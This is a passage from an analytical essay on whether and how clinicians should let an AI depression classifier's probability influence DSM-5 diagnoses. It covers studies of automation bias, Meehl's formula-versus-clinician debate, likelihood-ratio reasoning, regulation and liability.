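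Radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses 30% of the time when they saw its step-by-step reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time when they saw the brief version. These figures don't support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it answered briefly, so some of the radiologists' gain may come from better advice. The reasoning had no significant benefit in cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, but a separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness still found a benefit (p = .016). It therefore remains unclear whether the reasoning itself helped.

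The ranked list did worst. When its first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time. GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, which may account for part of the difference, but listing other possibilities evidently doesn't guarantee that radiologists will consider them.

Other studies have found no clear gain from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a 2026 review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, which wasn't a significant further improvement. *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics* describes a study in which explanations made clinicians more confident but no more accurate than ordinary AI support did.

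### A probability or a written explanation?

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026; a different Feng), people corrected an AI's wrong answers 37.5% of the time when they saw its probabilities and 16.2% of the time when they read a language model's explanation.

The participants were science and engineering students, not clinicians, and they solved abstract visual puzzles, with 20 people in each group. The AI was wrong on four of each student's ten puzzles, so the percentages represent 30 and 13 of 80 answers. Correction rates did not differ significantly across the four types of AI support (p = .055). The two displays also used different AI models, so the groups may not have seen the same mistakes.

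A student counted as correcting the AI only if they picked the right answer from eight options. Students working without AI solved only 24.6% of puzzles. Many students may have rightly doubted the AI but picked another wrong answer.

Cohen and colleagues then ran a similar experiment with 80 students and questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, which asks people to analyse written arguments. This time the written explanation did best:

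| Display | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The advantage in overall accuracy was large and significant. The paper also reports a significant difference in corrections, but it prints the same test statistic for both results, so one may be a copying error. Even with the best display, students left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

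Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit written problems, because a reader can compare the explanation with the argument on the page. For a visual puzzle, the reader has to translate the words back into shapes. The probabilities were also less useful in the LSAT experiment because they were poorly calibrated. The model often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, so people had little warning of the error.

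By this reasoning, written explanations should work better for a classifier that analyses what the driver says than for one that analyses his voice. A clinician can check a quotation against the transcript but can't easily check a claim about the energy at certain frequencies. PrISM's explanation fits this idea, since it pointed the Danish psychologists back to a questionnaire answer they could read for themselves.

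But people may not check an explanation even when they can. ADIS, the autism tool that Leroy and colleagues tested, underlines sentences and links them to DSM-5 criteria, so it is the closest to the symptom list of anything researchers have tried with clinicians. Trainees still got all four of their decisions wrong when its suggestion was wrong.

Trust ratings didn't show which display was better either. The average rating was highest among students who saw probabilities in the puzzle experiment (4.54 out of 5) and among those who read the language model's explanation in the LSAT experiment (4.45), but the differences weren't significant in either experiment.

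In another puzzle experiment, 27 students first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and finally its explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence in their decisions rose only after they saw the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale, even though it had not made them more accurate.

### Judging before the number appears

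A clinic can also change when clinicians see the output. Before opening the classifier's result, a clinician could mark each DSM-5 symptom, impairment and the exclusions as present, absent or unclear, and record her diagnosis. For the driver, she might mark sleep, appetite, energy and concentration as present, and mood and interest as unclear. She would then see the classifier's probability of 0.65. If she changed anything afterwards, she would note which criterion had changed and why.

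Nobody seems to have tested this procedure with a depression probability, but Xu, Hu and colleagues tested the order of human and AI judgements in their skin study. In half the conditions, people diagnosed each image first and then revised their answer with the AI's help. In the others, they saw the AI's output from the start and later reconsidered with it hidden.

The order did not significantly affect physicians' final accuracy. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, but the confidence interval ran from about 9 points in one direction to 5 in the other, so a modest effect is still possible.

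The researchers did find more deference when the AI came first. They called participants deferential if they got every image wrong that the AI got wrong. Among physicians who read the language model's explanation, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when the AI came first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* quotes the lead author, Orson Xu, calling this deference particularly strong.

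It may be less impressive than it sounds. With 153 physicians spread over eight conditions, each group had about 19 people, so 19 points is a difference of three or four physicians. The measure also confuses deference with difficulty. If a physician has an 11.5% chance of diagnosing any image correctly and the AI is wrong about two, the chance that she gets both wrong without ever looking at its output is

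(1 − 0.115)² ≈ 0.78

Most physicians would therefore count as deferential even if they ignored the AI. Random assignment should make the two orders comparable on average, but not reliably in groups of 19. This way of counting deference also weakens the study's finding that deferential people were less accurate to begin with, because less accurate people are more likely to miss both images, whatever they think of the AI.

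Committing to an answer first can also make people harder to persuade, as Jussupow and colleagues found with lung scans. In the staged puzzle experiment, when the AI disagreed with students, those least confident in their own answer switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for the most confident. This pattern is sensible if confident people are more often right, but that is doubtful for depression.

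I would still record the clinician's judgement before she sees the classifier's output. This gives the clinic a before-and-after record of reliance, and if the classifier disagrees with her, the criteria she marked as unclear are the ones to ask about. Zewe's article describes a related idea, in which the user states a hypothesis and the AI then suggests other conditions to consider.

### The 23% rise in acceptance

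*SimClinician* appears to have much more data on displays than any of these experiments. Its dashboard combines the patient's voice, transcript and facial movements, which an animated avatar reproduces to protect the patient's identity.

Acceptance of the AI's output rose 23% after researchers added an extra confirmation step for overrides, but the clinicians were simulated and the researchers had programmed their behaviour. Ninety-five percent of the decisions took less than about 139 milliseconds, too little time for a person to read the screen.

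The simulated trials also varied whether the dashboard showed explanations and whether it presented risk as a number or as coloured bands. But the decision rule has no term for either feature, so the simulation couldn't have detected an effect of either one.

If real psychologists accepted more outputs after such a change, their reliance wouldn't necessarily be better. An extra step for overriding discourages people from rejecting wrong outputs as well as right ones. With a classifier like the one in Feng's study, which would be wrong about more than half the people it flags, the extra step would make more sense before accepting a positive result, for example by asking the clinician which five symptoms she has confirmed.

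## Should a probability change a diagnosis based on DSM-5 criteria?

Suppose a clinician has just interviewed the bus driver and is 60% sure he meets the DSM-5 criteria. The classifier then gives a probability of 0.65. Whether she should change her mind depends on how the criteria relate to depression itself and on whether the model adds evidence she hasn't already used. With current classifiers, the number is usually a reason to ask the driver another question, and the diagnosis should depend on his answer.

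### Do the criteria define depression?

*DSM disorders and their criteria* (Kendler, 2017) describes two ways to understand the manual. On the constitutive view, having a disorder just means meeting its criteria, as being old enough to vote just means having reached a certain age. A classifier can then only supply evidence about whether a patient meets the criteria. If it gives the driver a probability of 0.95 but a careful assessment finds only four symptoms, he doesn't have major depressive disorder, and the output was misleading.

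On the indexical view, which Kendler prefers, the criteria are fallible signs of a disorder that nobody can yet observe directly. A patient could then be depressed with only four symptoms, or have the required five and not be depressed. So a classifier could in principle be right about a patient when the criteria are wrong.

Kendler's case is partly historical. Psychiatrists chose the criteria for DSM-III, published in 1980, from a larger pool of possible symptoms, and revised them in later editions as if they could be more or less accurate. The constitutive view also implies that it is incoherent to suggest the criteria misdiagnose anyone, and Kendler finds this implication implausible. Psychiatrists already treat scores on symptom scales as imperfect measures of something else. In studies of major depression, symptoms outside the DSM list performed about as well as those on it.

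The removal of the bereavement rule in DSM-5 supports Kendler's claim that the criteria are meant to identify something beyond themselves, though it doesn't prove that a single underlying condition exists. The driver might have failed the DSM-IV criteria because of that rule and could meet the DSM-5 ones. A defender of the constitutive view could reply that the revision changed the definition, as a parliament can change the voting age. Both editions would then be correct by definition, and there would be no further question about which described him better. But the people who dropped the rule presumably thought they were correcting something.

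An earlier paper by Kendler, *The Phenomenology of Major Depression*, compared the DSM-5 symptoms with psychiatric textbooks published between 1900 and 1960. The textbooks described 18 symptoms and signs of depression, and the DSM criteria for major depression or melancholia cover ten of them. The DSM doesn't separately list slow speech, one of the textbook signs, but a clinician can count it as part of the visible slowing in the fifth symptom. A speech classifier might therefore pick up a traditional sign of depression that the manual gives little weight.

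In *Measuring and defining* (2017), their reply to Kendler, Van Loo and Romeijn argue that the criteria both tentatively define depression and measure it, so they reject the choice between the two views. Scientists similarly used thermometers to measure heat while still working out what heat was. Doctors still both define and detect migraine by its symptoms.

In the eighteenth century, doctors diagnosed heart attacks from symptoms alone, such as chest pain and collapse, much as clinicians diagnose depression now. Doctors later connected these symptoms with diseased arteries, and then defined a heart attack as the death of heart muscle from lack of blood. They can now check for that with blood markers, electrocardiograms and scans, none of which is part of the definition. Depression has no such independent test. A classifier could become one only if researchers showed that its output is related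 to something beyond the symptoms, and a good match with PHQ-8 scores can't show that.

There may also be no underlying depression, separate from the symptoms, for a model to detect. According to *The Network Theory of Psychiatric Disorders*, some researchers think that symptoms cause one another and that these interactions make up the disorder. For example, the driver's early waking tires him out, and his tiredness ruins his concentration and keeps him from fishing. A model could still help to estimate which symptoms he has or how they will develop. Critics object that the theory relies heavily on which causal links seem plausible.

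### Can a model correct the criteria it learned from?

Even if the criteria are fallible, a model trained on diagnoses that follow them is poorly suited to correcting them. Van Oosterzee (2024), in *AI and mental health*, calls such models "expert mimicry systems". Developers train the model on patient data to reproduce clinicians' diagnoses, then test it against more diagnoses of the same kind, so a high accuracy score shows only that the model agrees with the clinicians.

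Suppose depression has an underlying cause and clinicians' diagnoses are wrong about 20 of 100 patients. A model that detected the cause perfectly would score 80% against those diagnoses, while a model that reproduced every diagnosis, mistakes included, would score 100%. Researchers would need labels based on the cause to discover that the first model was better, and nobody has them. Van Oosterzee concludes that a model trained on DSM labels can never be more valid or predictive than the clinician's own judgement.

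That goes too far, because clinicians also make mistakes in applying the criteria, and a model that learns from many clinicians can average some of these out. Suppose each of three clinicians applies the criteria correctly to 80% of patients and their mistakes are independent. The majority view is then right for about 90%:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

A model that learned to answer like the majority would outperform each of the three. Van Oosterzee mentions averaging several physicians' judgements to get better labels, and accepts in a footnote that a model that mimics physicians could be useful as a second opinion, for instance by exposing systematic underdiagnosis. She considers the reliability of DSM diagnoses generally acceptable, but the DSM-5 field trials found a kappa of only 0.28 for major depressive disorder, which leaves more room for improvement than she allows.

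Averaging clinicians' diagnoses can't correct a rule they all follow. If they all refuse to diagnose depression in patients with four symptoms, the model will learn to classify those patients as not depressed. Most depression classifiers don't even benefit from averaging, because their labels come from questionnaire cut-offs rather than clinicians' diagnoses.

Only evidence from outside the criteria can correct them. *The DSM validation method and its decision points* describes eight kinds of such evidence that Kendler listed in 1980, including illness in the family, events that trigger an episode, the stability of the diagnosis and response to treatment. Suppose a model kept flagging people with only four symptoms. If they relapsed as often as people with five, responded to the same treatments and had as many depressed relatives, the five-symptom rule would look too strict, and psychiatrists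 could revise it. In the meantime, clinicians can use the leeway the manual already gives them for people who fall just short of the criteria.

Van Oosterzee would rather have developers predict outcomes directly, such as which drug will help. Researchers can check these predictions against what later happens, without asking a clinician for the right answer. But models that predict outcomes can still perform poorly. A 2025 meta-analysis, *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, found that models missed more than half of the people who later went to hospital for self-harm or died by suicide, classifying them as low risk. The models did no better than traditional risk scales.

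### The case for letting a formula combine the evidence

The strongest argument for giving the 0.65 more weight comes from a dispute that Paul Meehl started in 1954 over how to combine the facts collected about a person. A clinician can weigh them in her head or enter them into a formula that always treats the same facts the same way.

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the comparison back to a 1928 study of 3,000 prisoners released on parole in Illinois. A sociologist counted how many of 21 favourable factors applied to each man, and three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. The psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

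A 1941 study closer to psychiatric practice compared psychiatrists' forecasts with a scale that added up 30 ratings, using each to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Many of these ratings were themselves clinical impressions.

| Outcome | Psychiatrists right | Scale right | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unimproved | 49% | 85% | 139 |
| Slightly improved | 34% | 46% | 31 |
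| Improved | 36% | 75% | 51 |
| Much improved | 41% | 86% | 66 |
| Remission | 52% | 90% | 56 |

Across all 343 patients, the scale was right about 81% of the time and the psychiatrists about 45%. The scale did this without laboratory measurements. Clinicians observed and rated the patients, and a fixed rule added up their ratings.

Grove and Meehl also break down the 136-study meta-analysis, in which formulas had an average advantage of about 10%. They counted a study as favouring one side if the difference was at least 0.1 on their scale of effect sizes, roughly the gap between being right 50% and 60% of the time. 64 studies favoured the formula, eight favoured the clinician and 64 were about equal. In most studies, the clinicians had all the formula's information and more. The clinicians' experience made little difference, and the eight studies that favoured them had nothing obvious in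 common. In the full report, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* by Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis.

Many clinicians say they use both a formula and their own judgment. Grove and Meehl think this evades the problem, because when the two give different answers about a patient, the decision can follow only one of them. Navandi and colleagues note in their survey of clinicians that Grove and Meehl even call it unethical to use the less accurate method.

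Applying the DSM-5 criteria for depression strictly is already partly mechanical. The clinician judges whether each symptom is present, then checks whether there are at least five, as criterion A requires. Grove and Meehl found that simple unweighted sums tended to do worse than formulas that weight each item, so a statistical model might well improve on the count. Its developers would first have to decide what it should predict better, such as relapse or response to treatment. They couldn't use the count-based diagnosis as the target, because no model could predict it better than the count itself.

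Meehl's argument is difficult to apply to depression classifiers mainly because whether a patient has depression depends partly on a psychiatrist's opinion, unlike whether a man breaks his parole. The argument also requires evidence that the model works on similar patients, which averages over 136 studies of other formulas can't provide. Good results on recorded interviews with an animated character don't show that a classifier works in a general practice.

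Diagnostic rules elsewhere in medicine haven't beaten doctors so clearly. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covers 46 comparisons across 13 medical conditions. The rules and the doctors missed a similar proportion of diagnoses in 36 of them. The rules missed fewer in two, but raised more false alarms, and missed more in the other eight.

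Clinicians and a machine learning model also had similar accuracy in a recent mental health study, though it concerned treatment rather than diagnosis. In *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial*, both predicted which adolescents who injured themselves would respond to an online treatment. The clinicians were right 63% of the time and the model 67%. The clinicians' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy, and their predictions didn't improve over time, so practice alone won't necessarily make a clinician better than a model.

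In the survey by Navandi and colleagues, clinicians who combined evidence by judgement generally believed they were more accurate than AI alone. The researchers see this as overconfidence, given the research on formulas. But for depression, neither clinicians' judgement nor AI has been shown to be better at predicting careful DSM-5 diagnoses, so nobody yet knows how many of these clinicians are wrong.

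### How far should the clinician move from 60%?

The driver's clinician starts at 60%, which means odds of 0.60 / 0.40, or 1.5. Suppose the classifier's output has a likelihood ratio of 4.3 for meeting the DSM-5 criteria. (A ratio for a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more would be the wrong one to use.) If the output is independent of everything she learned in the interview, she can multiply:

1.5 × 4.3 = 6.45, and 6.45 / 7.45 ≈ 0.87

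She should now be 87% sure, unless the model only analysed the answers that had already brought her to 60%. In that case, raising her estimate would count the same evidence twice. If she weighed the answers properly the first time, she should stay at 60%.

The likelihood ratio she needs is a narrower one than developers usually report:

odds after = odds before × P(output | criteria met, same interview) / P(output | criteria not met, same interview)

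Here P means "the probability of". In words, she has to ask how much more common this output is among people who meet the criteria than among people who don't, when all of them have given her the same interview as the driver. The more of the model's information she already has, the closer this ratio gets to 1. Most cases will lie somewhere between the extremes:

| Share of the model's evidence that is new to her | Likelihood ratio that applies | Probability after |
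|---|---|---|
| All | 4.3 | 87% |
| Half | 2.1 | 76% |
| A quarter | 1.4 | 68% |
| None | 1.0 | 60% |

(The shares are on a logarithmic scale, so "half" means the square root of 4.3.)

Meehl's argument implies that staying at 60%, as in the last row, is right only if the clinician combined the answers well. If a validated model combines the same answers better than she does, she should replace her estimate with the model's. In a clinic where 30% of patients are depressed, a likelihood ratio of 4.3 gives a probability of 65%, so she should move from 60% to 65%. She still has no reason to go to 87%, because that figure counts the same evidence twice.

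A clinic could measure the overlap by recording clinicians' estimates before they see any output, selecting the patients they put at about 60%, and having someone else give those patients a structured interview. If about 87% of those with an output near 0.65 met the criteria, the model would be adding independent evidence; if only 60% did, it would be adding nothing. Around 50 such patients would be enough to distinguish these results, but distinguishing 60% from 68% would take many more.

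### Speech and questionnaires

A model that uses only questionnaire answers will usually be near the 60% end if the clinician has read the questionnaire and asked about the same symptoms. The exception is a patient who admits something on paper that he denies in person, but the clinician can learn that from the form, as the Danish psychologists did when PrISM led them back to an answer about a phobia.

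A model that reads the interview transcript has the same limitation, since the clinician has just heard every word in it. The sound of the voice seems more likely to provide independent evidence, because clinicians don't measure pitch or the length of pauses, though they do hear when a voice is flat. In Langley's comparison, clinicians who listened to one-minute recordings agreed better with a standard severity scale than any of the models did, so they were evidently getting some information from the recordings too.

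The size of the errors gives a different picture:

| Who estimated severity | Agreement (1 is perfect) | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.47 | 10.98 |
| Model using sound | 0.35 | 10.69 |
| Model using text | 0.29 | 10.02 |
| Model using both | 0.33 | 9.71 |

The clinicians had the best agreement but also the largest errors. This can happen if clinicians distinguish mild from severe depression fairly well but give estimates that are too extreme, while the models keep all their estimates close to the average. Errors of about 10 points, on a scale from 0 to 60, are large for both the clinicians and the models. Clinicians' estimates also differed by gender, which is a reason not to treat their impressions as a neutral standard.

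None of these figures measures how much the models' evidence overlaps with the clinicians'. To measure that, we would need to know whether the models did better on the recordings that clinicians misjudged. One minute of speech is also much less than a clinician gets from a full interview, and estimating severity isn't the same as diagnosing. When a classifier listens to the same interview as the clinician, it is sensible to assume that she has already considered much of its evidence, and that 87% is too high.

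Observing a patient on a new occasion is more likely to provide new evidence than analyzing the old occasion in a more sophisticated way. If the driver had recorded himself at home on several mornings over the past two weeks, the recordings would cover times the clinician had not observed. They would also be more relevant to the criteria, which require most of the symptoms to be present nearly every day.

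### Screening, second looks, confirming and ruling out

Before the interview, the clinician knows little more than how common depression is in her clinic, so nearly everything in the classifier's output is new to her. This makes screening the most natural use for a classifier, provided someone has tested it in that setting. But if she starts the interview at 65% because of the driver's questionnaire, then raises her estimate when he repeats the same answers aloud, she counts those answers twice, just as she would if she saw the output after the interview.

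Using the probability to prompt a second look is also fairly safe. If she has decided that the driver isn't depressed but the classifier gives a high probability, she can go back to whatever she marked as unclear. The classifier doesn't have to be very accurate to justify one more question, as long as she doesn't end up rechecking half her cases.

Using the number to confirm a diagnosis is harder to defend. Even at 87%, about one in eight patients with that score would not meet the criteria, and the clinician can often identify them by asking about symptoms. A classifier trained on PHQ-8 scores also isn't trained to detect past mania, because the questionnaire has no questions about it. One of the students in Feng's study called the output a supplement to the criteria. It can suggest which symptoms to check, but it can't replace observing them.

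Negative results from current classifiers are too weak to rule out depression. Even if all the classifier's evidence were new to the clinician, a negative result from one like that in Feng's study would lower her estimated probability of depression from 60% only to about 33%, which is still too high for her to responsibly end the assessment.

The case for letting the probability affect the diagnosis is strongest when the clinician can't learn more by asking. Suppose the driver won't discuss his mood, his daughter has moved abroad, and the clinician must decide today. If a model tested in her clinic supplies evidence from outside the interview, she would lose information by ignoring it. She could then make the diagnosis, mark it "provisional" as the manual allows, and arrange to see him again. If she later learns that he has had a manic episode, that overrides the probability, as the broken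 leg does in Meehl's example.

### What the law requires

US law makes a distinction similar to the one between new and shared evidence. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must use medical information to support a health professional's decisions, and it must not analyse medical images or signals. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

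A tool that lists the driver's questionnaire answers under each DSM-5 symptom might qualify for the exemption. A classifier that analyses the sound of his voice probably wouldn't, because it processes a signal and few clinicians could check how it reached its result. The Food and Drug Administration's 2022 guidance also placed software that gives a risk score for a specific disease outside the exemption, though the agency loosened parts of its approach in January 2026. The developer of a product outside the exemption can still sell it but must meet the rules for medical devices, which often means getting the agency's authorisation first.

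The tools a clinician can check most easily use evidence she already has, so they add the least. A speech model is more likely to provide new information, but she has to take more of its output on trust, so there is good reason to require stronger proof of its accuracy.

The EU's AI Act instead regulates how people oversee the system. It counts AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside body's assessment, as diagnostic software generally does. Under Article 14, developers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and decide to disregard or reverse that output. The design must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

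These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally set August 2027 as their starting date, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year. When they do apply, the right to override an output may not be enough to prevent errors. Clinicians in the experiments on mammography and ear infections were free to ignore the AI, and many still followed it when it was wrong.

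### Who is responsible if the number is wrong?

Physicians worry about being blamed whichever way they decide. *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports interviews with 21 psychiatrists and 21 family doctors at one health system in the US Midwest. The doctors discussed hypothetical cases, including one in which an AI listed possible diagnoses with a risk score for each.

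One psychiatrist thought that a doctor who trusted the tool would still be at fault if the patient died by suicide, because the doctor is supposed to oversee it. A family doctor worried about overriding a tool that flags a patient as a suicide risk. If the doctor talked to the patient and judged that there was no immediate danger, but the patient then died, the flag the doctor overrode would be on record. Others weren't sure whether the doctor, the hospital or the developer would be responsible.

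The interviews took place in early 2022, before these physicians could have had much experience with current AI, and only 29% of those invited took part. The interviews also describe physicians' fears, not court decisions. Still, the second fear could affect diagnoses. A clinician who would otherwise conclude that the driver is grieving might diagnose depression because his file contains a probability of 0.65, even though that number adds no evidence.

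Some of the same physicians saw a use for the number. A family doctor said it could help persuade reluctant patients to accept more tests, because they could see that the computer's result was concerning too. But if that result comes from the patient's own answers, the patient is hearing the same evidence twice and may well mistake it for a second opinion.

Good notes would help with both problems. If the clinician records which criteria she found were met, which she ruled out and what she asked after seeing the output, a colleague or a court can judge her reasoning without treating the 0.65 as the correct answer. A note that she "considered the AI result" would not give them enough detail to do this.
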